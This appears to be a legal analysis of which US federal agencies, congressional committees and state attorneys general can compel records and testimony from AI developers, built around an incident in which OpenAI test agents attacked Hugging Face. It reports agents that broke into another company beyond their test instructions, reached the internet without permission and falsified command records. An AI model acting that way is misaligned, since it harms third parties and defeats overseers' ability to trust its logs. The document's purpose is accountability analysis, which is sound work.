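Commerce also enforces export controls, which require a license to send certain goods, software and data abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can subpoena records and testimony about possible violations. That power would be useful for investigating stolen model weights that had reached a foreign buyer. It would be of little use in the Hugging Face case unless the agents had also sent controlled technology out of the country.

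The SEC protects investors. Once it opens a formal investigation, its staff can subpoena documents and testimony. Its antifraud rules cover private companies that sell shares as well as publicly traded ones. Anthropic's filing gives the SEC more statements to check. If a developer hid a serious incident from investors, the SEC could demand its internal reports to find out who knew. But a company that described an alarming incident fully and accurately would have complied with these rules, even if it never found the cause.

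### The federal testing center

The government's specialists in testing frontier models work at a Commerce Department center now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the AI Safety Institute and was later called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The center has no subpoena power. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that it tests models under voluntary agreements, first with Anthropic and OpenAI and, from May 2026, also with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. After an incident, its staff would need the developer's permission to examine the model, much as METR did.

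Hatheway doubts that the center is independent of the industry, since it calls itself the companies' "primary point of contact" in government. Its independence from the White House is also in question because its officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

### Grounds for refusing a federal demand

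A company has several arguments for resisting a civil demand, but most are weak. The leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), arose when the FTC ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order about their pricing. The Supreme Court held that a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate just to satisfy itself that nobody is breaking the law.

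Courts judge relevance against the purpose in the FTC's resolution, which gives the commissioners a reason to word it broadly. Courts also consider the burden on the company, but in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington required companies objecting on this ground to show that compliance would threaten to disrupt or seriously hinder their normal business. OpenAI could hardly show this for the transcripts it has already collected for METR. It would have a better argument against a demand for all its training data, much of which may have nothing to do with the incident.

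The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it gives company records little protection. Under *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), an agency can order a company to produce records without a warrant or probable cause, as long as the demand is reasonable. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to search a business that had refused to let them in. FTC staff can therefore demand copies of OpenAI's logs, but they cannot search its data center without its consent or a warrant.

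The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them. Companies have no such right, and *Braswell v. United States* (1988) holds that an employee in charge of company records must hand them over even if the records incriminate that employee. Employees can still refuse to answer incriminating questions, which could slow the FTC's investigation, because an executive's lawyer may well advise silence while prosecutors could still bring charges over a hack.

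Developers worry most about trade secrets, but secrecy alone seldom justifies withholding evidence from a federal agency. The Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege. The law protects them mainly after the company has handed them over. Federal employees who reveal a trade secret without legal authority commit a crime, and the FTC Act bars the FTC from publishing one. The FTC might therefore obtain the training data that METR wants to search but be unable to tell the public much about it.

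A company can also accuse the agency of bad faith. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, the Supreme Court said courts should not enforce a summons issued to harass someone or to pressure them in another dispute. Anthropic has told investors it expects disproportionate government scrutiny to continue, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to support this. Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's task force on AI. But a judge would want evidence of an improper motive, and OpenAI received a similar demand on the same day.

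### Are the existing powers enough?

Ferguson says the United States should use the legal tools it already has. He thinks Congress should consider new powers only if consumer protection and product liability law prove insufficient, and that it should not listen only to the leading companies about how to regulate them. Walker says Ferguson suspects those companies of trying to frighten the public into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

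He also rejects the idea that agents act on their own. According to The Straits Times, he claims that audit trails from recent incidents show the systems carrying out instructions. This is at best half right for the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software flaws in a test but had not told them to attack another company. Whether the agents were following instructions may matter less to the FTC than to a prosecutor, since a practice can be unfair or deceptive even if nobody intended harm.

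Chairman Ferguson's conference remarks emphasizing audit trails do not bind anyone, though they may encourage companies to keep better logs. Zweifel-Keegan thinks this emphasis creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorized a task and what limits applied.

Bullock and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing law could not support a complete system of federal AI oversight. They were considering licensing the creation and release of models, a much bigger task than investigating an incident. On collecting information, their assessment is closer to Ferguson's. The FTC's October 14 demands support that assessment, since the agency needed no new law to send them.

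A stronger argument for new law is that agencies may lack the expertise to investigate. Hatheway observes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. The FTC could hire experts or ask CAISI for help, but none of these civil powers clearly lets an agency order the experiments that METR proposes for finding root causes.

The Commerce Department comes closest to having what such an investigation needs, with subpoena power in one office and experienced model testers in another. A secretary of commerce could try to combine them by demanding incident records under the Defense Production Act and giving them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to analyze. The developer could challenge the demand's link to national defense, and even if it handed over the records, it could refuse to let CAISI run the model.

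## What can Congress compel?

Congress can demand evidence from an AI developer without suspecting it of breaking any law. Several members wrote to OpenAI with questions about the Hugging Face incident in 2026, but no one is legally required to answer such a letter.

### The power to investigate and its limits

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court inferred the power to conduct them in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute corruption subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. When Mally did not appear, the Senate had him arrested. The Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that Congress cannot legislate well without information and that some people will provide it only if compelled.

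*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited Congress's power to compel testimony. John Watkins, a union organizer, answered a House committee's questions about himself but would not name people who had left the Communist Party. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had never made clear how its questions related to its inquiry. The Court added that Congress is not a law enforcement agency or a court, and may not expose people's affairs just for the sake of exposing them.

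The Court restated these rules in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), when House committees sought President Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. It set a stricter test for subpoenas seeking a president's papers, but that test would not help an AI company. Under the ordinary rules, a subpoena must serve a valid legislative purpose, and Congress may not use one to enforce the law or try someone for wrongdoing.

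Most inquiries can meet this standard. Rapallo (2026) explains in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* that a demand need not relate to a particular bill, as long as it serves a function the Constitution gives Congress. OpenAI would find it especially hard to object, because in September it asked Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules, and how its agents reached the internet is plainly relevant to writing them. The inquiry would not become law enforcement just because it turned up evidence of a crime.

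A committee must also keep to the subjects its chamber has assigned it. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), a House committee on lobbying demanded the names of people who had bought political books in bulk, and the Supreme Court held that the committee's mandate did not cover that demand. OpenAI could try a similar argument against a subcommittee on disaster management, one of the panels now questioning it. The argument would be weaker against the full committee, which covers homeland security.

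### Letters, subpoenas and contempt

Any member of Congress can send a company a letter. However, individual members, including the senior minority member of a committee, cannot open an official investigation or issue a subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations*. Ignoring a letter is not normally a crime, but companies often cooperate, partly to avoid a subpoena or bad publicity. Rapallo cites a two-year House investigation of drug prices that collected 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without any subpoenas.

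A letter that opens a committee investigation has somewhat more legal weight. Federal laws against lying to Congress and obstructing its inquiries cover investigations under a committee's authority, but do not clearly cover one member's private questions.

A committee can approve a subpoena by majority vote, and some committees let the chair issue one alone. In the 1990s Dan Burton, a Republican who chaired the House oversight committee, issued more than a thousand that way. Most Senate chairs need the consent of the senior minority member or a committee vote, but Bloomberg Law reports that the Senate let the chair of its homeland security committee issue subpoenas alone in the Congress now ending.

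A House committee can also have its lawyers question a witness under oath in private, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). If the witness's lawyer objects to a question, the chair rules on the objection. Only a committee member can appeal, and the appeal goes to the full committee instead of a judge.

If the company refuses to comply, Sullivan & Cromwell's *120th Congress* (2026) lists three ways to enforce the subpoena:

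- **Criminal contempt.** The full House or Senate votes to refer the case to the federal prosecutor in Washington. The Justice Department says it may decline to prosecute, and it sought indictments of only two of the ten people the House referred between 2008 and 2023. A conviction can mean up to a year in jail, but it does not itself produce the documents.
- **A civil lawsuit.** A judge can order the company to comply. These suits are rare and usually involve senior government officials.
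- **Inherent contempt.** The House or Senate detains the person itself, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty. Neither has done this since 1935.

Enforcing a subpoena can take many months. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed documents from the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site. The Senate authorized a lawsuit in March 2016, and in August a judge ordered him to hand over the documents. Negotiation can also take months before enforcement begins. *House Report 119-469*, the House Oversight Committee's contempt case against Hillary Clinton, describes more than five months of talks before she refused to appear for a deposition in January 2026. House subpoenas also expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so a company that receives one late in the term may be able to resist until it expires.

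If Democrats control Congress in 2027, any criminal contempt prosecution would depend on President Trump's Justice Department. A lawsuit looks more promising, particularly for the Senate, because a federal statute expressly lets it sue private parties to enforce its subpoenas.

### The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI

The requests came from both parties and had different degrees of authority behind them.

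| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they sought | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | The Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee | A briefing from OpenAI | A subpoena was possible if they used their committee's procedures |
| August 10 | Representative Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats | Public release of the logs and answers to 23 questions | None |
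| September 9 | Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | Answers to seven questions | None by himself |
| September 9 | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican subcommittee chair | Answers to 16 questions, and documents | A subpoena was possible, perhaps only with colleagues' support |
| September 16 | Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent | A private briefing from three outside experts | None |

The August letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether any had left notes to help later models escape control. OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. It provided some of the incident logs, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). But Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released them as asked and had mostly pointed to published material, including METR's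 report. He listed nine matters it had not addressed, including what happened to the stolen credentials and data and whether it had told any government agency about the incident. He gave OpenAI until September 15 to answer in full, but could not compel it to do so.

According to a headline in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026), only the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, could put AI chief executives under oath. That was probably true politically, but under the rules Rapallo describes, a few Republicans on the relevant committee could have joined the Democrats to call a special meeting and vote for a subpoena, even if the chair objected.

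In his letter, Senator Blumenthal asked about METR's inquiry more directly. He wanted to know whether OpenAI had denied the researchers anything they requested and why it had given them data from such a limited period (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Both would be good questions to ask a witness under oath.

Hawley's inquiry was the most formal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and demanded a wide range of documents, including internal policies, by October 1. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, he also objected that METR could not query the research model behind most of the attack. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson responded publicly by pointing to the detailed report the company had already published.

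The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* emphasizes that Hawley's letter to OpenAI was not a subpoena. It argues that the useful questions now are about decisions inside the company, such as who let the tests restart on July 8. OpenAI may have answered Hawley privately, but no answers appear to be public.

The Sanders briefing was not an investigation of OpenAI. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists three speakers sharing an hour, none of them from an AI company: the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, and METR's Ajeya Cotra. All three came voluntarily. Cotra could tell senators what she had learned at OpenAI, but only within whatever confidentiality terms still bound her.

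According to Mother Jones, the Hawley investigation looks more like a mild concession to public anger than a path to serious regulation. The magazine's doubts about OpenAI's cooperation seem fair, given how the company treated Casar's request. Still, a letter can lead to a subpoena if its author has the votes for one.

That fall, three Republican House chairs made a much firmer demand of the chip maker Nvidia. They were investigating chip smuggling and the Chinese military's use of Nvidia products. On November 12 they gave Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive, until 8 p.m. the next day to agree to an interview "or a subpoena will be issued," according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel*. The threat was credible because the chairs had the power to issue one. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s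 worst harms* (2026) reports that Huang faced lawmakers twice in early December, once in private and once in public.

### The change of majority in January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Casar wants AI chief executives to testify under oath, and that Senator Ed Markey has warned technology executives they will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing." Casar will still need a committee to act, because being in the majority does not give a member subpoena power.

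The Senate homeland security committee may matter most for the Hugging Face case. Its expected chair, Maggie Hassan, has advertised for investigators and an adviser on AI security and safety, according to the National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. If the committee keeps its current rule, she could subpoena OpenAI without a vote. Hawley will lose his chairmanship but could support her.

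*What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) predicts subpoenas early in the year, once committees have organized and adopted their rules. AI safety will have to compete with other subjects for the committees' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about what they plan to investigate, and as of November 24 its five most recent entries all concerned Nvidia.

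Developers may fear publicity more than being held in contempt. The FTC has to protect trade secrets, and METR had to accept redactions, but a congressional committee controls its own records and can publish them in a report or quote them at a hearing. Morrison Foerster advises companies to assume that anything they give Congress will become public. It also warns that committees do not consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege, although they often compromise. But the Supreme Court remarked in *Mazars* that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep that privilege, so OpenAI could contest a demand for its lawyers' files on the incident.

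Employees can invoke the Fifth Amendment before a committee. The committee can seek, by a two-thirds vote, a court order that compels them to testify and bars prosecutors from using what they say. This immunity can ruin a later prosecution. Congress granted it to Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, and an appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because his testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

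### Bringing in outside experts

Few members of Congress or their staff could interpret thousands of agent transcripts. Federal law lets standing committees hire consultants, so a committee could subpoena the records and pay researchers like METR's to analyze them. The consultants would work for the committee and have no power of their own, but OpenAI could not choose them or limit what they told the committee.

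Congress can also ask its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to investigate. The GAO mainly examines federal programs, so it could check, for example, whether the government's AI testing center responded well to the incident. It can subpoena a private company only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see, such as some records of federal contractors. Those would probably not include the Hugging Face logs.

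A temporary commission can have much broader access. Congress created the 9/11 Commission by law in November 2002 and gave it ten members, none of them current government officials. The president chose the chair and congressional leaders chose the rest. Issuing a subpoena required either the agreement of the chair and vice chair or the votes of six members. The commission subpoenaed the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration and New York City, and it interviewed more than 1,200 people before it reported in July 2004.

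A commission has only the powers that its law provides. The commission that Congress created in 2020 to oversee pandemic spending could hold hearings but could not issue subpoenas. A commission may also break a promise of confidentiality. Sullivan & Cromwell recalls that in 2010 a lawyer objected to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's plan to publish Citigroup's documents and recordings of interviews, which the commission had repeatedly said it would use only to draft its report.

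### What a commission on the Hugging Face incident could do

A commission with powers like the 9/11 Commission's could subpoena the message boards from May onward and the records of the July 19 compromise, which OpenAI kept out of METR's inquiry. It could question under oath the staff who advised in June that the test did not have to stop. It could also demand METR's notes, Hugging Face's server logs and the contracts that set the terms of METR's visit. The three researchers OpenAI fired could testify about why they thought they were fired.

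Rerunning the research model would be harder to compel. The law that created the 9/11 Commission covered testimony and documents, but not experiments. Congress would have to explicitly require the developer to preserve the model and let the commission's experts test it.

The commission could not charge OpenAI with a crime or fine it, because prosecution belongs to the executive branch, punishment belongs to the courts, and Congress cannot give a commission powers that Congress itself lacks. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that a body partly chosen by congressional leaders could investigate, but ruled that it could not enforce the law. The commission could send its evidence to prosecutors, as the law on the financial crisis commission provided. If it only finds facts, it can also use the simpler procedures that the Court approved in *Hannah v. Larche*.

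Delay is a bigger problem after an AI incident. Congress passed the law creating the 9/11 Commission fourteen months after the attacks. In that time, an AI developer could have deleted most of its ordinary logs. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, want a permanent federal body that can start work at once.

Creating either kind of body requires a law, which President Trump could veto. He responded to the midterm results with the word "VETO." The House or Senate could avoid a veto by setting up a select committee, which needs only a vote of that chamber. Its members would be politicians, but they could issue subpoenas and hire the same experts.

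## What can state officials compel?

A state attorney general can usually demand a company's records without waiting for Congress or a federal agency. Every state has a statute against deceptive or unfair business practices, and these statutes generally let the attorney general issue subpoenas or civil investigative demands before filing a lawsuit. Most predate frontier AI by decades, but their general wording covers AI developers. A few states have also passed frontier AI laws, which rely mainly on reports from the developers.

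### Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI

On August 3, 2026, fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, protect whistleblowers, and stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. They could not enforce these requests by letter, but they warned that courts can punish a company for destroying evidence if a lawsuit follows. After receiving the letter, OpenAI would have difficulty claiming that it had not expected a lawsuit.

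Alabama went further on August 20, when its Attorney General's Office issued *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which ordered OpenAI to produce documents and written answers by September 14. The subpoena relied on the Code of Alabama's *Section 8-19-9* (2023), which lets the attorney general subpoena documents and physical evidence from anyone, and question people under oath, when investigating possible violations of the state's consumer protection law. If the recipient refuses without a lawful excuse, the state, like the FTC, must ask a court to order compliance.

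In its press release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the office said it wanted to find out whether OpenAI had broken that law by failing to ensure its products were safe.

The subpoena's sixteen requests cover much more than METR's agreement did. Alabama demanded all documents about the July attack and the testing that led to it, the names of everyone involved, and a detailed description of the safeguards, which OpenAI had kept out of METR's inquiry. It also demanded records of any other break-in by an OpenAI agent, regardless of date. Its request for all materials about the unreleased research model could cover the weights and training data, though Alabama did not ask to run the model.

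OpenAI also has to preserve relevant records, list anything it withholds as privileged, and have an employee swear that the response is complete. An employee who knowingly swears to this falsely could face prosecution.

In one request, Alabama asks OpenAI to name everyone who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the request has no date limit. The names could lead Alabama to useful witnesses, but OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics to supply them.

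OpenAI has some grounds for objecting. The Next Web notes that none of the requests mentions Alabama consumers. The statute refers to documents, physical evidence and sworn testimony, so OpenAI could also dispute whether it has to write new answers. It could argue that the demand for "all" documents on so many subjects is too broad, although a judge might narrow the demand rather than reject it.

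Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would send a technical report to relevant government authorities. Two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, the chief counsel who signed the subpoena, said the state had been in contact with OpenAI but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought." Knowles (2026) reports in *Katherine Robertson* that she wanted to learn what had happened, why, and how OpenAI would fix it before deciding on further legal action.

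Robertson also said that attorneys general have "a lot more agile" tools than Congress. Alabama issued its subpoena within a month of the lab's first public disclosure, before any known federal demand about the attack. But if OpenAI refused to comply, Alabama would have to go to court and could lose its advantage in speed.

### Demands, lawsuits and charges

Other states had begun investigating OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. On June 12, 2026, the New York attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 attorneys general, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). The attorneys general sought records on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree too readily. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively," according to *OpenAI hit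 with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

That investigation concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, so it may not extend to a hacking test inside the company. But the subpoena covers OpenAI's deep learning models, and the states could issue another.

In April Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in a 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. The suspect allegedly used the chatbot to plan the attack. In a separate action in June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had knowingly released an unsafe product. OpenAI says it cooperated with law enforcement and that its models repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek help.

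| State action in 2026 | What it means legally | What OpenAI risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from fifteen attorneys general | A request and a warning | No immediate penalty, but a subpoena may follow |
| Multistate and Alabama subpoenas | Demands for evidence, with no finding of wrongdoing | A court order, then punishment for contempt |
| Florida's lawsuit | A formal accusation that OpenAI broke civil law | Losing the case by default |
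| Florida's criminal investigation | An inquiry into a possible crime | Court enforcement of subpoenas, or a search warrant |

If Florida's prosecutors went further and charged OpenAI or a person with a specific crime, they would have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. The state's civil lawsuit has a lower standard of proof and also lets the state demand evidence under a judge's supervision.

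### What developers must report under the frontier AI laws

California passed the first state frontier AI safety law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. It took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026, and the law's main requirements take effect in stages.

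All three apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The strictest duties and the penalties in the table below apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that it occurred | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
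| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
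| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Express power to demand records or inspect the developer after an incident | None | None, but the office can make rules requiring more information | None |

New York's governor had also proposed fifteen days, but legislators won the shorter deadline, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

Officials may not learn much from a report. California's reporting section, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not require logs. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. The public cannot obtain the reports under any of the three states' open records laws and will see only anonymized summaries.

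The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk," which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Based on the published facts, the Hugging Face attack caused none of these harms.

The incident might fit the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' falsified command records might count as deception. The category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking. It is harder to determine whether the falsified records showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If they did, and if OpenAI discovered the incident when it linked its agents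 to the attack on July 20, it had until August 4 to report to California. The public has no way to check whether OpenAI filed a report.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training in case the models break into other companies' systems, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What officials can do after a report

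None of the three laws expressly lets officials send investigators to the developer, question its staff or demand its logs after an incident. New York's comes closest because the state's new office can consider rules that require further information after one. Such a rule could require a root-cause report, but the developer would still write it.

The attorneys general can sue for penalties. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2026), a large developer can owe up to $1 million if it fails to report an incident or to follow its own frontier AI framework, the safety plan the law requires it to publish. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A lawsuit might burden the company more by forcing it to hand over internal records.

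State officials can also use older powers. California's attorney general can inspect records and issue subpoenas under a general statute on investigations by state departments. New York's attorney general can subpoena businesses over repeated or persistent illegality. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to isolate its tests, California could investigate whether it kept the promise. These powers might not help if a developer reported on time and followed a weak framework, even if nobody understood why the model had escaped.

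### Auditors in Illinois and verifiers in Connecticut

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the bill's sponsors dropped this and other requirements to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

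Each large developer in Illinois will have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. Unlike METR at OpenAI, the auditor will have a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents.

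The developer can still require auditors to read materials on its premises and can restrict their notes. It must publish the audit report within thirty days of receiving it and send a copy to the state, but it can first remove trade secrets and sensitive security information. The state has no express right to the full version. An annual audit won't necessarily explain a particular incident, though it may reveal that the developer did not follow its incident response plan.

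Connecticut is trying a voluntary approach. Its governor signed a broad AI law in May 2026, summarized in Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot program in which the state will approve up to five independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess whether AI models meet standards for preventing harm. The pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030.

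An organization that wants approval must tell the state which risks it will assess, what level of risk it considers acceptable, how it will measure the results and how it will avoid conflicts of interest. Developers then decide whether to seek verification. The organizations have no subpoena power, but they must share data with the state. Officials can revoke an organization's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the organization claimed to prevent and its methods prove seriously deficient.

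A developer sued over an injury or property damage can offer its verification as evidence in its defense, provided the harm falls within what the organization assessed. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the organization or ignored a required correction. The verification does not protect the developer against a lawsuit by the attorney general.

### Private lawyers working for a state

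The federal Appointments Clause does not cover state officials, so states choose investigators under their own constitutions and statutes. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, but the legislature chooses the attorney general in Maine, and the state supreme court does in Tennessee.

States also have some freedom to hire private lawyers for investigations and lawsuits. Many states pay them a contingency fee, a share of any money the state wins. This lets a small office take on a large company without paying lawyers in advance, but it also lets lawyers with a financial stake in the outcome help exercise government power.

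The California Supreme Court addressed the problem in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010). Several counties and cities had hired private firms on contingency to sue makers of lead paint. In 1985, the same court had disqualified a private lawyer because a city had promised him double his hourly rate if he won a case against an adult bookstore. The paint companies argued that this decision barred all contingency fees in such cases.

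The court disagreed, but required government lawyers to keep real control of the case. They must be able to veto the private lawyers' decisions, and a senior government lawyer must supervise personally. Only the government can decide whether to settle. Defendants must also be able to contact the government's lawyers without going through the private firm.

California could therefore hire a private firm to sue OpenAI, as long as state lawyers made the important decisions. But the court noted that the paint makers, unlike the bookstore, did not risk having to close a current business, so a lawsuit to stop a developer from training models might face a stricter rule. The decision does not bind other states, and even in California it would not allow contingency fees for criminal prosecutions.

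Companies have also resisted subpoenas by objecting to these arrangements. In *State v. Actavis Pharma* (2017), opioid makers objected that New Hampshire had hired a contingency-fee firm to help investigate them. The state's supreme court ruled against the companies, but only after the dispute had lasted more than a year.

### Jurisdiction and federal preemption

An Alabama court can order OpenAI to obey the subpoena only if it has jurisdiction over the company, which is based in San Francisco. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people injured in car crashes could sue Ford in their home states, even though Ford had first sold the cars elsewhere. Ford did extensive business in those states, and the claims were related to that business.

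OpenAI offers ChatGPT in Alabama, but its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and most ran on a model that nobody could buy, so the attack had little connection to the state. Alabama would have a stronger case if it focused on what OpenAI had told customers there about safety. California wouldn't have this problem with a company based there. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming a contact person before they operate in the state, which should at least make them easier to reach.

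Congress could also limit the states through preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order could not cancel those laws by itself. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law overriding them, though the proposed FRONTIER Act has reopened the question.

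Alabama's investigation is probably safer from preemption than SB 53 because it relies on a general consumer protection law. The rejected ban had an exception for general laws that treat AI like other technologies. Each of the three frontier AI laws lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard that the state has approved as equivalent. New York would still receive copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required outside audits.

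### First Amendment challenges

Officials cannot use an investigation to punish speech. In 2023 Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, reported that the social network X had shown companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, opened a consumer protection investigation of the group and demanded its records. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that stopped Paxton from enforcing the demand while the case continued, because the group was likely to prove that he had retaliated against it for its reporting.

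In 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made such challenges easier to bring. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a Christian group that runs pregnancy centers and opposes abortion, for information including donors' names. Lower federal courts dismissed the group's lawsuit as premature because no state court had ordered it to comply. The Supreme Court ruled that the group could sue because the demand was already discouraging people from associating with the group. The Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful.

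OpenAI would struggle to use either case against Alabama, which opened its investigation because of a hack. The company would need evidence that the state was really punishing it for its speech, such as its lobbying on AI laws. A nonprofit like METR might have a better claim if it criticized a state's AI policy and the state then demanded the names of its donors.

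## When must a federal investigator be appointed as an officer?

States choose investigators under their own laws, but the Appointments Clause limits who can choose a federal one. If an AI investigator is an officer of the United States, the president, a court or the head of a department must make the appointment, and sometimes the Senate must approve it. An agency can hire an ordinary employee, adviser or contractor without following these rules. If the government misclassifies an investigator, a developer may be able to challenge the investigator's authority in court.

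Under the current test, from the Supreme Court's *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), a person is an officer only if they hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority under federal law. If a person meets both conditions, a court asks whether the officer is principal or inferior, because that determines who can make the appointment.

### Continuing and occasional work

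In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Supreme Court held that a surgeon who examined pensioners for the federal government was not an officer because his duties were "occasional and intermittent." He earned two dollars for each certificate and might examine fifty people in a year or none. The Court said that a man hired to supply the pension offices with coal would have as good a claim to be an officer.

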